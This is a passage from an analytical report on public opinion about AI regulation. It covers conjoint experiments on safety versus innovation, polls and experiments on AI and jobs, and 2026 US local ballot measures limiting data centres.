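|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Author | government authorities | technology firms |
| Level | national | international |

The respondent has to pick one, even if she likes both or neither. She then rates each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). If she picks Proposal 1, she may have wanted safety, a government author, or national rules, and we can't tell which from a single answer. But the software draws new features for every pair, so safety also appears in proposals from technology firms and in international ones. Over many pairs, the safety proposals and the innovation proposals have the same mix of authors and levels, so if people choose one kind more often, the purpose must be the reason.

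Researchers usually report the marginal mean, which is how often respondents choose proposals with a given feature, averaged over all the other features. For safety, it is

marginal mean = times respondents chose a safety proposal ÷ times they saw one.

If purpose made no difference, the marginal mean would be 50 percent for both safety and innovation. Respondents always choose one proposal from each pair, so if safety is 6 points above 50, innovation is 6 points below it.

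### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In December 2025, the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from its online panels, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, respondents read a few sentences about what AI does in that field, what some people hope for and what others fear.

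Respondents chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. They also preferred proposals written by governments to those written by technology firms, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

When the two proposals differed in purpose, people chose safety over innovation about 61 percent of the time. The 56 percent figure is lower because it includes pairs in which both proposals aimed at safety. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals, and the software never showed two identical ones, so a safety proposal had seven possible opponents, of which three also aimed at safety and four aimed at innovation. When two safety proposals are paired, one of them wins whatever people think of safety, so safety proposals average 50 percent in those pairs. They must therefore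 average about 61 percent against innovation proposals to bring the total to 56 (3/7 × 50 + 4/7 × 61 ≈ 56).

The national results vary widely around that average. In the table, a plus sign means people preferred the option named first, and an asterisk marks gaps that Lundgren and Tallberg could not distinguish from chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Chose safety when purposes differed | Governments over firms (points) | International over national (points) |
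|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | 69% | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | 68% | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | 65% | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | 62% | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | 58% | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | 53% | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | 51% | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | 61% | +2.9 | +2.9 |

The American split of 65 to 35 is much narrower than the one in a Fox News poll, where voters said by 80 to 19 that regulation should put the public interest before innovation. This is partly because respondents in a conjoint also weigh other features of each proposal. Someone who likes safety but distrusts the government may pick the innovation proposal because of who wrote it. Some people also pick carelessly, which pulls every result towards an even split.

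Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries prefer safety, but this is too strong for China and India, where the preference is statistically significant only without survey weights. India's sample contained so few people with little education that some of them had to count as much as 17 average respondents. Dropping the weights makes the Indian estimate more precise but less representative of Indians.

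The pooled figure also gives the seven countries equal weight. India and China have nearly four fifths of the seven countries' combined population, and weighting by population would shrink the gap in favour of safety from 12.5 points to about 5. The strong preference for safety is therefore found mainly in the United Kingdom, Germany, the United States and South Africa, with a weaker preference in Brazil.

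In China, respondents' choices depended far more on who writes the rules than on the rules' purpose. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India want growth from technology more than people in richer countries do. Chinese respondents were also the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Some may have been reluctant to say they preferred companies to the government in a survey taken in a one-party state, which would inflate the 10-point gap in favour of government-written rules.

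On average, Americans showed no preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The American average could be near zero because people don't care or because they have strong but opposing preferences. The second seems more likely, given the party divide over international coordination in the Fox News poll.

### Combinations and ratings

A proposal's purpose mattered more than its other two features combined. The published estimates imply that people would choose a safety proposal with national rules written by technology firms 53 percent of the time against a random alternative, but an innovation proposal with international rules written by governments only 47 percent of the time. So although people prefer governments to write the rules, on average they would rather let companies write safety rules than have governments write rules to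 promote innovation.

The most popular combination was international rules written by governments with a focus on safety, at 59 percent, and the least popular was national rules written by companies with a focus on innovation, at 41 percent. Lundgren and Tallberg liken the least popular combination to the current American approach, and it also came last among Americans.

However, even the least popular combination averaged about 4.5 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, and the most popular averaged about 4.8. People who pick safety over innovation in a pair are mostly choosing between two options they like, as one would expect if they hold both goals and put one first.

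The ratings are weaker evidence for Lundgren and Tallberg's conclusion that people want regulation of every kind. Chinese respondents rated everything higher than other respondents did, which probably reflects how they use rating scales. Respondents also weren't given the option of no regulation. In a separate question, respondents in every country supported regulating AI on average, with scores from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. But the question asked whether they agreed that AI "requires regulation", so agreement bias may have raised the scores.

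### Who puts safety first

Before the experiment, respondents said whether they saw AI as more of an opportunity or a risk. Those who saw more of a risk preferred safety by a much wider margin. So did people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Similarly, those who agreed that their country should work with others "even if this reduces" its sovereignty preferred international rules, while those who disagreed had almost no preference.

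Converse mostly failed to find links of this kind between one opinion and another. Respondents who answered at random would not have produced the links in these experiments. The links show that many people's choices followed from what they believed about AI, though they don't prove that every individual is coherent.

Left–right ideology, by contrast, made little difference to any of the three preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favour government authors more than people on the right, but found only a modest gap. They measured ideology with questions about incomes, public ownership and welfare, across seven countries with very different parties, so they could have missed a gap between Democrats and Republicans.

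Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The better-off group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The groups did not differ significantly on international rules.

However, across the whole sample, people with more education and higher incomes were more likely to agree that AI requires regulation. They seem to want governments to regulate AI more, but with less emphasis on safety. Most people who write laws about AI belong to this group, and may underestimate how much other people care about safety if they judge by their colleagues.

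Some of the gap may reflect differences between countries. High earners made up 48 percent of the Indian sample and 35 percent of the Chinese one, but only 13 or 14 percent of the American, British and German samples. The high earners pooled from all seven countries could therefore include a large share of people from India and China, where people care least about the choice between safety and innovation. The researchers also did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs to be repeated within single countries before anyone relies on it.

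### Whether an average shows what most people want

In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) object to a common way of reading these results. A feature can raise the average even if most people dislike it, because the average combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it.

*Discussion* (Imai 2020) reproduces their example with five voters and four candidates. The example applies equally to AI proposals if a proposal's purpose replaces the candidate's sex and its author replaces the candidate's party.

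| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Innovation, from government | Safety, from firms |
| 2 | Safety, from government | Safety, from government |
| 3 | Innovation, from firms | Innovation, from firms |
| 4 | Safety, from firms | Innovation, from government |

Three of the five voters prefer innovation to safety when both proposals have the same author. Yet if all five vote on all six possible pairs, safety proposals win 16 of the 30 votes (53 percent) and innovation proposals win 14 (47 percent). Safety wins more votes because voters 4 and 5 care most about purpose and choose safety every time it is paired with innovation. The other three care most about the author, so purpose decides their vote only when the authors are the same.

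Abramson and colleagues also show how to put limits on the share of people who prefer a feature, and similar reasoning applies to the 12.5-point gap. Each purpose appears in four of the eight proposals, and each proposal can be paired with seven others, so each purpose appears 28 times. In 16 of those appearances, it is paired with the other purpose. Someone who wants safety above everything chooses it in all 16 pairings, a personal gap of 16/28, or 57 points. Someone who mildly prefers innovation, and considers purpose only when two proposals are otherwise tied, chooses innovation in 10 and safety in 6, a gap of 4/28, or 14 points the other way.

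A public in which 38 percent were devoted to safety and 62 percent mildly preferred innovation would therefore produce the observed average (0.375 × 57.1 − 0.625 × 14.3 = 12.5). At the other extreme, 98 percent could prefer safety. The American result implies only that at least about 44 percent do. Only the British gap is large enough to imply a majority, of at least 51 percent. These limits assume that each person answers without mistakes and prefers the same purpose whatever the author and level.

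The low end of the range is far-fetched. It would require 62 percent of people to feel strongly about who writes the rules or at what level they apply, but to disagree so evenly that neither feature moved the average by more than 3 points. Lundgren and Tallberg could rule it out by looking at the pairs in which the two proposals differed only in purpose, which should be about one pair in seven, or some 18,300 pairs. The share of respondents who chose safety in those pairs would estimate the share of people who prefer it when the proposals are otherwise the same.

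Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto defend the average, replying that it should reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose voters slightly prefer candidates who share their handedness. Since most voters are right-handed, a huge majority would favour a right-handed candidate over an otherwise identical left-handed one. But rival candidates always differ in other ways, so handedness would decide almost no votes, and a conjoint average would correctly put its effect near zero. In their account, the average measures how much a feature would change a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is what most researchers who study elections want to know.

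Imai thinks both sides have their mathematics right and disagree only about which quantity is more useful. They would have no disagreement if a feature's effect never depended on the other features or on who was answering. In the AI experiment, each feature's effect hardly depended on the other two, but it clearly differed from person to person. Ganter (2023), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the right quantity depends on whether a researcher wants to uncover people's preferences or to predict which option they will select.

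Both the average and the share matter for AI policy. A senator deciding whether to present a bill as a safety measure or an innovation measure should look at the average, because the bill will have many other features and strong feelings will count. Someone who wants to know whether most people put safety first needs the share who do, which the average doesn't give. Even the senator should be careful, because Lundgren and Tallberg's three-line proposals don't closely resemble any bill. Humphreys (2025) warns in *Survey experiments* that it is hard to infer effects on real vote shares from conjoint effects, even when the experiment closely resembles the election.

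### How consistent the answers were

Respondents' preference for safety was about the same in all three fields: 12 points in the workplace, 12 in policing and 14 in warfare. That could mean that they apply one principle to very different uses of AI, or that they look for the word "safety" and ignore the rest. Their other answers are evidence against the second explanation. They had no clear preference between governments and firms for writing workplace rules, but preferred governments by nearly 5 points for policing. They preferred international rules by 5 points for warfare and by only about 2 for the other fields. These differences make sense, because weapons cross borders and office software is mostly a matter for employers.

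Similar averages across fields don't show that the same people chose safety each time. When the purposes differed, people chose safety 61 percent of the time for the workplace, 60 percent for policing and 62 percent for warfare. These shares add up to 183 percent, but by the overlap bound they would have to exceed 200 percent to guarantee that anyone preferred safety in all three.

The preference for safety was about as strong in the first set of pairs that respondents saw as in later sets. The preference for governments over firms was less consistent, as the published tests imply a gap of about half a point in the first set and more than 4 points in the second. Apparently, most people began with no view on who should write the rules, and some formed one while taking the survey.

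Respondents also favored the proposal listed first, choosing Proposal 1 in 56 percent of pairs. This is a plain case of incoherence, though it doesn't distort the averages, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. Being listed first helped a proposal about twice as much as having a government author or international rules, and about half as much as aiming at safety instead of innovation. If the other choices split evenly, about 12 percent of choices went to Proposal 1 regardless of its content.

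Inattention probably explains much of this. Nearly 40 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, including more than half of those in India. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers seem to have hidden real preferences more than they created false ones.

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) measured carelessness directly by repeating eight well-known conjoint studies with new respondents. People who saw the same pair twice within moments made the same choice only about 75 percent of the time. If each answer has the same chance e of being a slip, two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 75 percent agreement implies that e is about 15 percent. Slips at that rate would make a true split of 65 to 35 look like 61 to 39. Respondents in the AI experiment may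 have slipped less often because they had only three features to read. Clayton and colleagues also found that correcting for slips sometimes weakens or reverses a result.

The same 75 percent would result if half the respondents had firm preferences and the other half answered at random. Converse and his critics disagreed about whether people answer surveys this way, and the 75 percent figure can't resolve that disagreement.

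Lundgren and Tallberg's data could be used to test individuals' consistency more directly than their averages do. If the software drew each pair independently, about one respondent in ten saw the same pair of proposals twice within a given field. The share who chose the same proposal both times would measure consistency on AI policy itself. In roughly 650 cases, a respondent's three pairs in a field would also have covered every pairing of three proposals. If people answered at random, a quarter of these cases would be circular, with the respondent choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A much lower share would be good evidence that their preferences are transitive.

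### Jobs, the national lead and cost

None of the features described a proposal's downsides. Respondents who chose safety gave up a regulation meant to promote innovation, but they were not told that safety rules would delay a model or a medicine. They may have assumed that innovation would continue without help. The experiment therefore shows which purpose people want regulation to serve, but not how much progress they would give up for safety.

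Job protection wasn't a separate feature either, though it may have influenced the answers. The text before the workplace pairs mentioned call centres, warehouses and translation, and a worry that AI could replace many jobs. Respondents who had just read that could easily have taken "people's safety against AI harms" to include keeping their jobs, so the 12-point gap in the workplace set can't show whether they put safety or job protection first.

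Similarly, no proposal would have put a respondent's country ahead of its rivals or behind them, although the warfare text mentioned battlefield advantages. A preference for national rules is a poor measure of how much respondents care about a national lead.

The examples of harm given to respondents were lost jobs, biased policing and weapons that operate without human oversight. Nobody read about engineered pathogens or general-purpose systems that escape control, and no proposal included mandatory standards for the most advanced models. Politicians who work on catastrophic risks therefore can't assume that the results apply to them. People might want protection from those risks even more, or find them too remote to matter. Ehret's *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, a conjoint experiment in five countries, varied both the economic and the ethical features of AI systems, and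 both strongly affected people's choices.

To test all four goals together, a conjoint would need a feature for each, with specific levels. The features could be the safety tests a law requires, the months of delay to new models, the number of workers who lose their jobs, and whether the country leads China, ties with it or trails it. With three levels per feature, there would be 81 possible proposals. Researchers could then estimate how much of one goal people would give up for another. If mandatory tests raised a proposal's support by 10 points and a six-month delay lowered it by 10, the average respondent would be willing to wait about six months for the tests.

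Respondents would have to accept those numbers for the sake of argument, but some would still assume that strict tests cause long delays. Researchers could see how much such assumptions matter by running a smaller experiment in which they tell one group how long the tests would take and let another group guess.

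## Experiments on jobs, prices and worker protection

Americans expect AI to do more for the economy than for workers. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and CivicScience. The share who thought AI would speed up economic growth was 10 points larger than the share who disagreed, but on whether it would create more jobs, pessimists led by 30 points. If we score hopeful answers as +1, neutral answers as 0 and pessimistic answers as −1, the average is 0.4 higher for growth than for jobs. One person's score can be at most 2 points higher for growth than for jobs, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent were more hopeful about growth.

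These people's expectations are consistent, because an economy can grow while employment falls. But they face a harder choice than people who expect AI to increase both. To find out whether they would accept job losses in exchange for economic gains, researchers have to ask about both in one question.

### Lower prices and lost jobs

In November 2023, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment on 6,000 Americans and Canadians for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. Each respondent judged four scenarios drawn at random from a set of 81, which the researchers describe in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Coming AI Backlash*. In one scenario, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and created 25 percent more jobs in data science. In another, customer service lost a quarter of its jobs and prices stayed the same.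 Some randomly chosen respondents read about offshoring (moving work abroad) instead of AI.

In every scenario, respondents were at least as sensitive to changes in price as to changes in employment, so a large price cut could, in their view, make up for many lost jobs. This makes sense for most people, since they buy phones but don't work in phone manufacturing.

The result depends on the sizes of the price and job changes the researchers chose, so it doesn't show that people would trade 1 percent of jobs for 1 percent off prices. Halving a price is a large change. Losing a quarter of the jobs in one occupation is a large change for that occupation but a much smaller one for the country. If the scenarios had paired a 5 percent price cut with the loss of a quarter of all jobs, employment would probably have mattered more.

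Respondents also preferred AI to offshoring. Even when the two have the same effects on jobs and prices at home, people have a reason to treat them differently if they mind where the work goes or hope that AI will bring other benefits. If they care only about those effects, they should judge the two alike. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) reports that Americans are more likely to turn to authoritarian leaders when companies move jobs overseas than when they automate them, although automation tends to eliminate more jobs.

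The preference for AI was stronger among Democrats. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024) also reports that Democrats were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers, while Republicans were more sceptical when it threatened employment.

Some of the same researchers had already tested whether hearing about the benefits at all makes a difference. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) told about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States about a company that was introducing new computer technology. One group read a news article that mentioned only lost jobs and lower wages. Another read that the technology would create some jobs, destroy others and possibly lower prices, but saw no numbers. A third saw four tables with randomly varied figures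 for jobs, wages and prices.

People who read about unspecified benefits judged the company's decision fairest, followed by those who saw figures and then those who read only about the costs. The researchers suspect that the first group imagined larger gains than the figures showed. If so, a politician who promises vague benefits from AI will do better than one who gives an honest estimate, at least until people expect the benefits to arrive.

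Price mattered most in the tables too. People were much more likely to call automation fair when prices fell by 20 to 50 percent, and less likely when more jobs disappeared or wages fell. Wage rises made no clear difference. It also did not matter whether the company made cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines. This could mean that people were consistent, or that they overlooked the product, since cheaper vaccines surely do more good than cheaper phones.

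Hearing about the benefits did not change which policies people wanted. All three groups liked retraining most and limits on trade and skilled immigration least. People can consistently call a layoff fair and still want help for those who lost their jobs. Support for a tax on automation didn't change either, which is harder to explain because people who find automation fairer have less reason to tax it.

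### Which AI systems people would ban

In an older conjoint experiment, from 2019, Sönke Ehret showed 932 people in five countries pairs of algorithms and asked which of the two the government should ban. The algorithms varied in seven ways, including the risk that people like the respondent would lose their jobs. The table gives the main results from *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*. Each number is the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people would ban an algorithm with that feature. An asterisk marks effects that could easily be due to chance.

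| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment for people like the respondent | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

(The Indian figure in the first row is for a "somewhat high" risk.)

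If the effects simply add up, an algorithm that threatened the respondent's job but created jobs elsewhere was about as acceptable as one that did neither. The sum of the first two rows ranges from −6 points in China to +2 in Germany and Chile. Respondents evidently considered more than their own pay, since, as Ehret points out, the new jobs would go to society as a whole while the unemployment would hit people like them.

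Respondents also cared about how the algorithm behaved. Ehret compared well-behaved systems, which gave users control of their data, treated groups equally and were easy to understand, with systems that did the opposite. Respondents in every country were at least as inclined as average to ban a badly behaved system, even if it created jobs and threatened none. Germans were less inclined than average to ban a well-behaved system, even if it put many people out of work and created no new jobs.

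The study is small, with fewer than 200 people per country on average, all volunteers from online panels. Respondents also had to ban one algorithm from each pair, so the results can't show how many would have banned neither. In 2019, hardly anyone had used a chatbot that could write an essay.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a much larger survey. The survey covered 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea and nine European countries in 2024 and 2025. Demand for strict rules on AI in the workplace fell sharply when the scenario included new jobs as well as lost ones. It was highest when companies cut jobs without making extra profit.

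Surprisingly, people objected most to layoffs that benefited nobody, which suggests that they were weighing gains against losses. If resentment of rich companies were behind the demand for rules, people should want the strictest rules when layoffs make shareholders richer.

People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum, and supporters of the radical right responded as much as anyone. This is consistent with people wanting rules because of how AI affects employment, and not only because of their party's view of regulation.

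### Job worries in 2026

These experiments told respondents what AI would do, and the promised gains were part of the appeal. By 2026, many Americans doubted that they would see any gains. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports March 2026 surveys by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats. Only 36 percent trusted leaders who said that AI would create productivity that benefits everyone, and 26 percent trusted leaders who said it would not cause widespread job losses. A voter who would accept some layoffs in return for cheaper goods may still oppose them if she thinks prices will not fall.

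In a survey of 6,594 people, 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and the same share were concerned about young people finding fewer job openings. Seventy-two percent were concerned that AI would drive down wages for people like them, and 56 percent that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year.

That last figure is odd because only 52 percent in the same survey were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year for any reason. If the same people answered both questions, at least 4 percent were concerned about the specific loss but not the general one, the same inconsistency as in the answers to YouGov's questions about extinction.

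Other polls also find that the worry is widespread. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that 53 percent of respondents in June worried about a job in their household. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up 7 points in a year. The two figures are closer than they look. If each of two workers in a household has a 27 percent chance of being worried, independently of the other, the chance that at least one is worried is 47 percent.

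Blue Rose Research also asked what the government's priority should be. Fifty-eight percent chose help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". Twenty percent chose incentives for companies to innovate and outcompete the rest of the world, even if those companies profit while eliminating American jobs. Trump voters preferred help for workers by 50 percent to 24 percent.

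This question comes closer than most to a choice between jobs and the national lead, but the comparison isn't fair. The innovation option combines continued progress, the national lead, corporate profits and layoffs, so a person could reject it because of the profits or the layoffs. The drawback of helping workers falls on technology companies, and many people would be glad of that. The help consists of new jobs and benefits such as health care for people whom AI has already replaced, so someone who chose it may be willing to let AI take the jobs, provided that the government supports the people who lose them.

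*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses the Blue Rose report as a Democratic messaging document, noting that the report's last slide shows which messages increase support for Democrats. This criticism is fair for the forced-choice questions, whose wording favours one side, but weaker for the findings on job worries, since Reuters/Ipsos found nearly the same level of worry in a poll that was not designed for political messaging.

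### What political statements changed

Politicians might be able to turn these worries into support for a policy. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Among the 3,304 people who read no political statement, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24 percent expected an increase. Sixty-four percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The questionnaire had just asked about employment, so the 64 percent figure is weak evidence about demand for rules against catastrophic risk.

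Only 24 percent of respondents knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, even though a correct answer could earn them a small payment. The others thought that chatbots follow a fixed set of rules or copy the way a human brain works.

Everyone else read a short statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, they warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, they called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

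They then chose whether to support one of three petitions on Change.org, which matched the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing. The asterisk marks an effect that could easily be due to chance.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
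| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8* |

The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign any petition. The pessimistic statement did not, so the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness by 6.7 points, and the whole increase was for the pessimistic petition. This is one result from many subgroups, so it needs replication, but it would matter if it held up because older people vote more than others.

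Willingness dropped most clearly in the United States, by 5.1 points for both the optimistic and the balanced statement. In Germany and Italy it dropped by between 1.4 and 3.0 points, which could be due to chance in each country alone. However, Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries, so the effect may be real but smaller in Europe.

Zaller and Feldman's theory offers one explanation. Most people already expected AI to destroy jobs, so the pessimistic statement added to the reasons they already had in mind. The other two gave them opposing reasons, and people with reasons on both sides have less cause to sign. But the theory doesn't fully fit, because the drop came mainly from people who had expressed no clear view of AI's effects beforehand. They may just have learned that the subject was more complicated than they thought.

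About 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign a petition, and about 3 percent did. The polling company allowed the link only on the final screen, when some people had probably tired of the survey. Signing was also public, whereas telling a survey that you will sign commits you to nothing. Pollsters who report that large shares of the public are ready to act on AI should expect a similar gap between what people say and what they do.

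About 340 people actually signed a petition. Of these, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, which asked for policies that promote AI and policies that protect workers, while 36 percent chose the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Among people who had read no statement and only said they would sign, about 36 percent chose the balanced petition. Support for both kinds of policy was therefore more common among those who took the trouble to sign, so it was not just a careless answer from people who agree with everything.

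The statements had less effect on support for particular policies. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of nine, which included minimum wages, a universal income, breaking up technology companies, training and a tax on robots. All three statements slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, for redistribution and for education. More people chose the robot tax after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by more than 3 points. The pessimistic statement caused a large rise in demand for intervention, but it did not raise support for any single policy by as much.

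Some of these results look contradictory. In the United States, the optimistic statement lowered the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 5.7 points but raised the share who chose education and training, which is also an intervention, by 5.9 points. The most likely explanation is that people took "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" to mean restricting the technology, which training doesn't do. They also answered the first question yes or no but chose from a list for the second, and the list may have suggested ideas they hadn't considered.

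When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in the policies they wanted. But one speech by an unknown politician is a weak test of what a party could do in a long campaign. People who had made few mistakes on the comprehension questions responded about twice as strongly as the full sample.

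### Wanting a remedy without knowing which

Demanding that the government act without favouring any particular action is not necessarily incoherent. People often want a problem solved without having a view on how, as when a patient with chest pain wants treatment but has no opinion about which drug.

Suppose AI could create many new jobs, gradually change existing ones, or greatly reduce employment. A voter scores each policy from 0 to 10 by how well it would serve the country in each case (the scores are invented).

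| Policy | New jobs | Gradual change | Hollowed-out employment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Retraining | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Income support | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 |

If she thinks the three futures are equally likely, income support scores highest. If she raises the chance of gradual change to 40 percent and gives the others 30 percent each, retraining scores 5.6 and income support 5.5. No action is still far behind at 3.2. Her preferences are coherent in both cases and she firmly favors action, but a small change in her forecast can change which remedy she chooses. A speech or a news story could easily change that choice without changing her values.

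Experts are no more certain. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts their views into much the same three futures and finds that their forecasts diverge sharply. Tawil argues that governments should start acting anyway, because the case for acting does not depend on knowing which forecast is right. The 64 percent who wanted intervention in Battiston and colleagues' survey could have made the same argument. In that survey, 29 percent of respondents gave no clear view when asked to describe in their own words how AI and automation were changing work.

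People with definite beliefs about AI have definite preferences about policy, as we would expect if uncertainty explains the lack of a favourite remedy. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and grouped them by their beliefs about who wins and loses from AI. People who expected AI to replace workers and harm consumers were more likely to prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. Those who expected AI to improve workers' skills were more likely to favour retraining, education or social insurance, according to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*.

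The public does lean towards some policies over others, and people seem to want to keep working more than they want compensation for not working. When Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect people from job losses due to AI, 54 percent chose creating good jobs, 17 percent giving people money and 15 percent neither. Fathom found a similar preference for active support over leaving workers to the market. Retraining ranked first in the four-country experiment on automation and again in the November 2023 survey, with an average of about 4 on a five-point scale.

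Republicans in the 2023 survey are an exception. They gave immigration restrictions an average of 4.0 and trade restrictions 3.5, about the same as retraining. These figures, from *The Coming AI Backlash*, contradict the paper's own claim that respondents of every party put retraining first. The researchers argue that keeping foreign workers out would not stop companies from adopting AI and might speed it up by making labour more expensive. If they are right, these Republicans have coherent preferences but a mistaken belief about the policy's effects, like the citizens who want more public services because they underestimate the cost.

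CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) found more supporters than opponents for 61 of 79 economic policies for AI. CSAIP, which develops such policies, tested them with Blue Rose Research. Respondents read a short argument for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it, with no "not sure" option. The top dozen policies each had at least 70 percent support, a lead of at least 40 points. Policies on jobs and training did better than those on taxes, income support or company ownership.

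Eighteen policies failed, so respondents were not approving everything. But they judged each policy separately, so the survey can't show which of the 61 they would fund first. When Blue Rose Research asked about funding, respondents could choose between two taxes that almost none of them would have to pay: 49 percent chose a tax on companies that profit from AI, and 27 percent chose a tax on fortunes above $50 million.

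*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a commentary from May 2026, argues that anxiety about AI will become a real backlash only when people demand concrete punitive policies, and that this is a long way off. Some of those demands already appear in polls. Fifty-five percent of Blue Rose Research's respondents wanted technology companies to be financially responsible for the jobs that AI eliminates, compared with 24 percent who would let them profit as much as the market allows. The polls can't show whether voters would still make that demand once companies replied that it would raise prices, which mattered most to people in the earlier experiments.

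Even retraining, the most popular remedy, is ambiguous. Magistro asks whether it means teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI is less likely to affect. Two accountants might both tell a pollster that they support retraining, even if one wants a course in using AI because she expects it to make her faster, and the other would rather train as a nurse because she expects AI to replace her.

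## How AI counted in the 2026 US elections

Survey respondents can support a restriction without giving anything up, but a town that bans data centres may lose jobs and tax revenue. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

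### What the local measures proposed

| Proposal | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centres only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for large developments | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
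| Extra review of certain developments | 1 | Failed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Failed |

In Grove City, Ohio, a development will now need voters' approval if it covers over 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or uses over half a million gallons of water daily. In Perry, Ohio, companies that want certain tax breaks for very large data centres must give the community financial guarantees. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected extra review of data centres and other developments, which was the only result that suited the industry. Because the proposal wasn't limited to data centres, some people may have voted against it for unrelated reasons.

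People who wanted limits had to vote yes on 28 of the measures, and 27 of those passed. The other 13, on which they had to vote no, all failed. So a habit of voting yes or of rejecting any change can't explain the results. In Illinois, voters in different places rejected five non-binding statements of support and approved two of opposition.

Bonatesta's tally records winners but not margins. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) gives the margin for one earlier vote, in April, when 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require voter approval for tax-financing districts worth more than $10 million, which cities can use to support data centres. In November, Edgewater, Florida, voted "overwhelmingly" to write a ban into its charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

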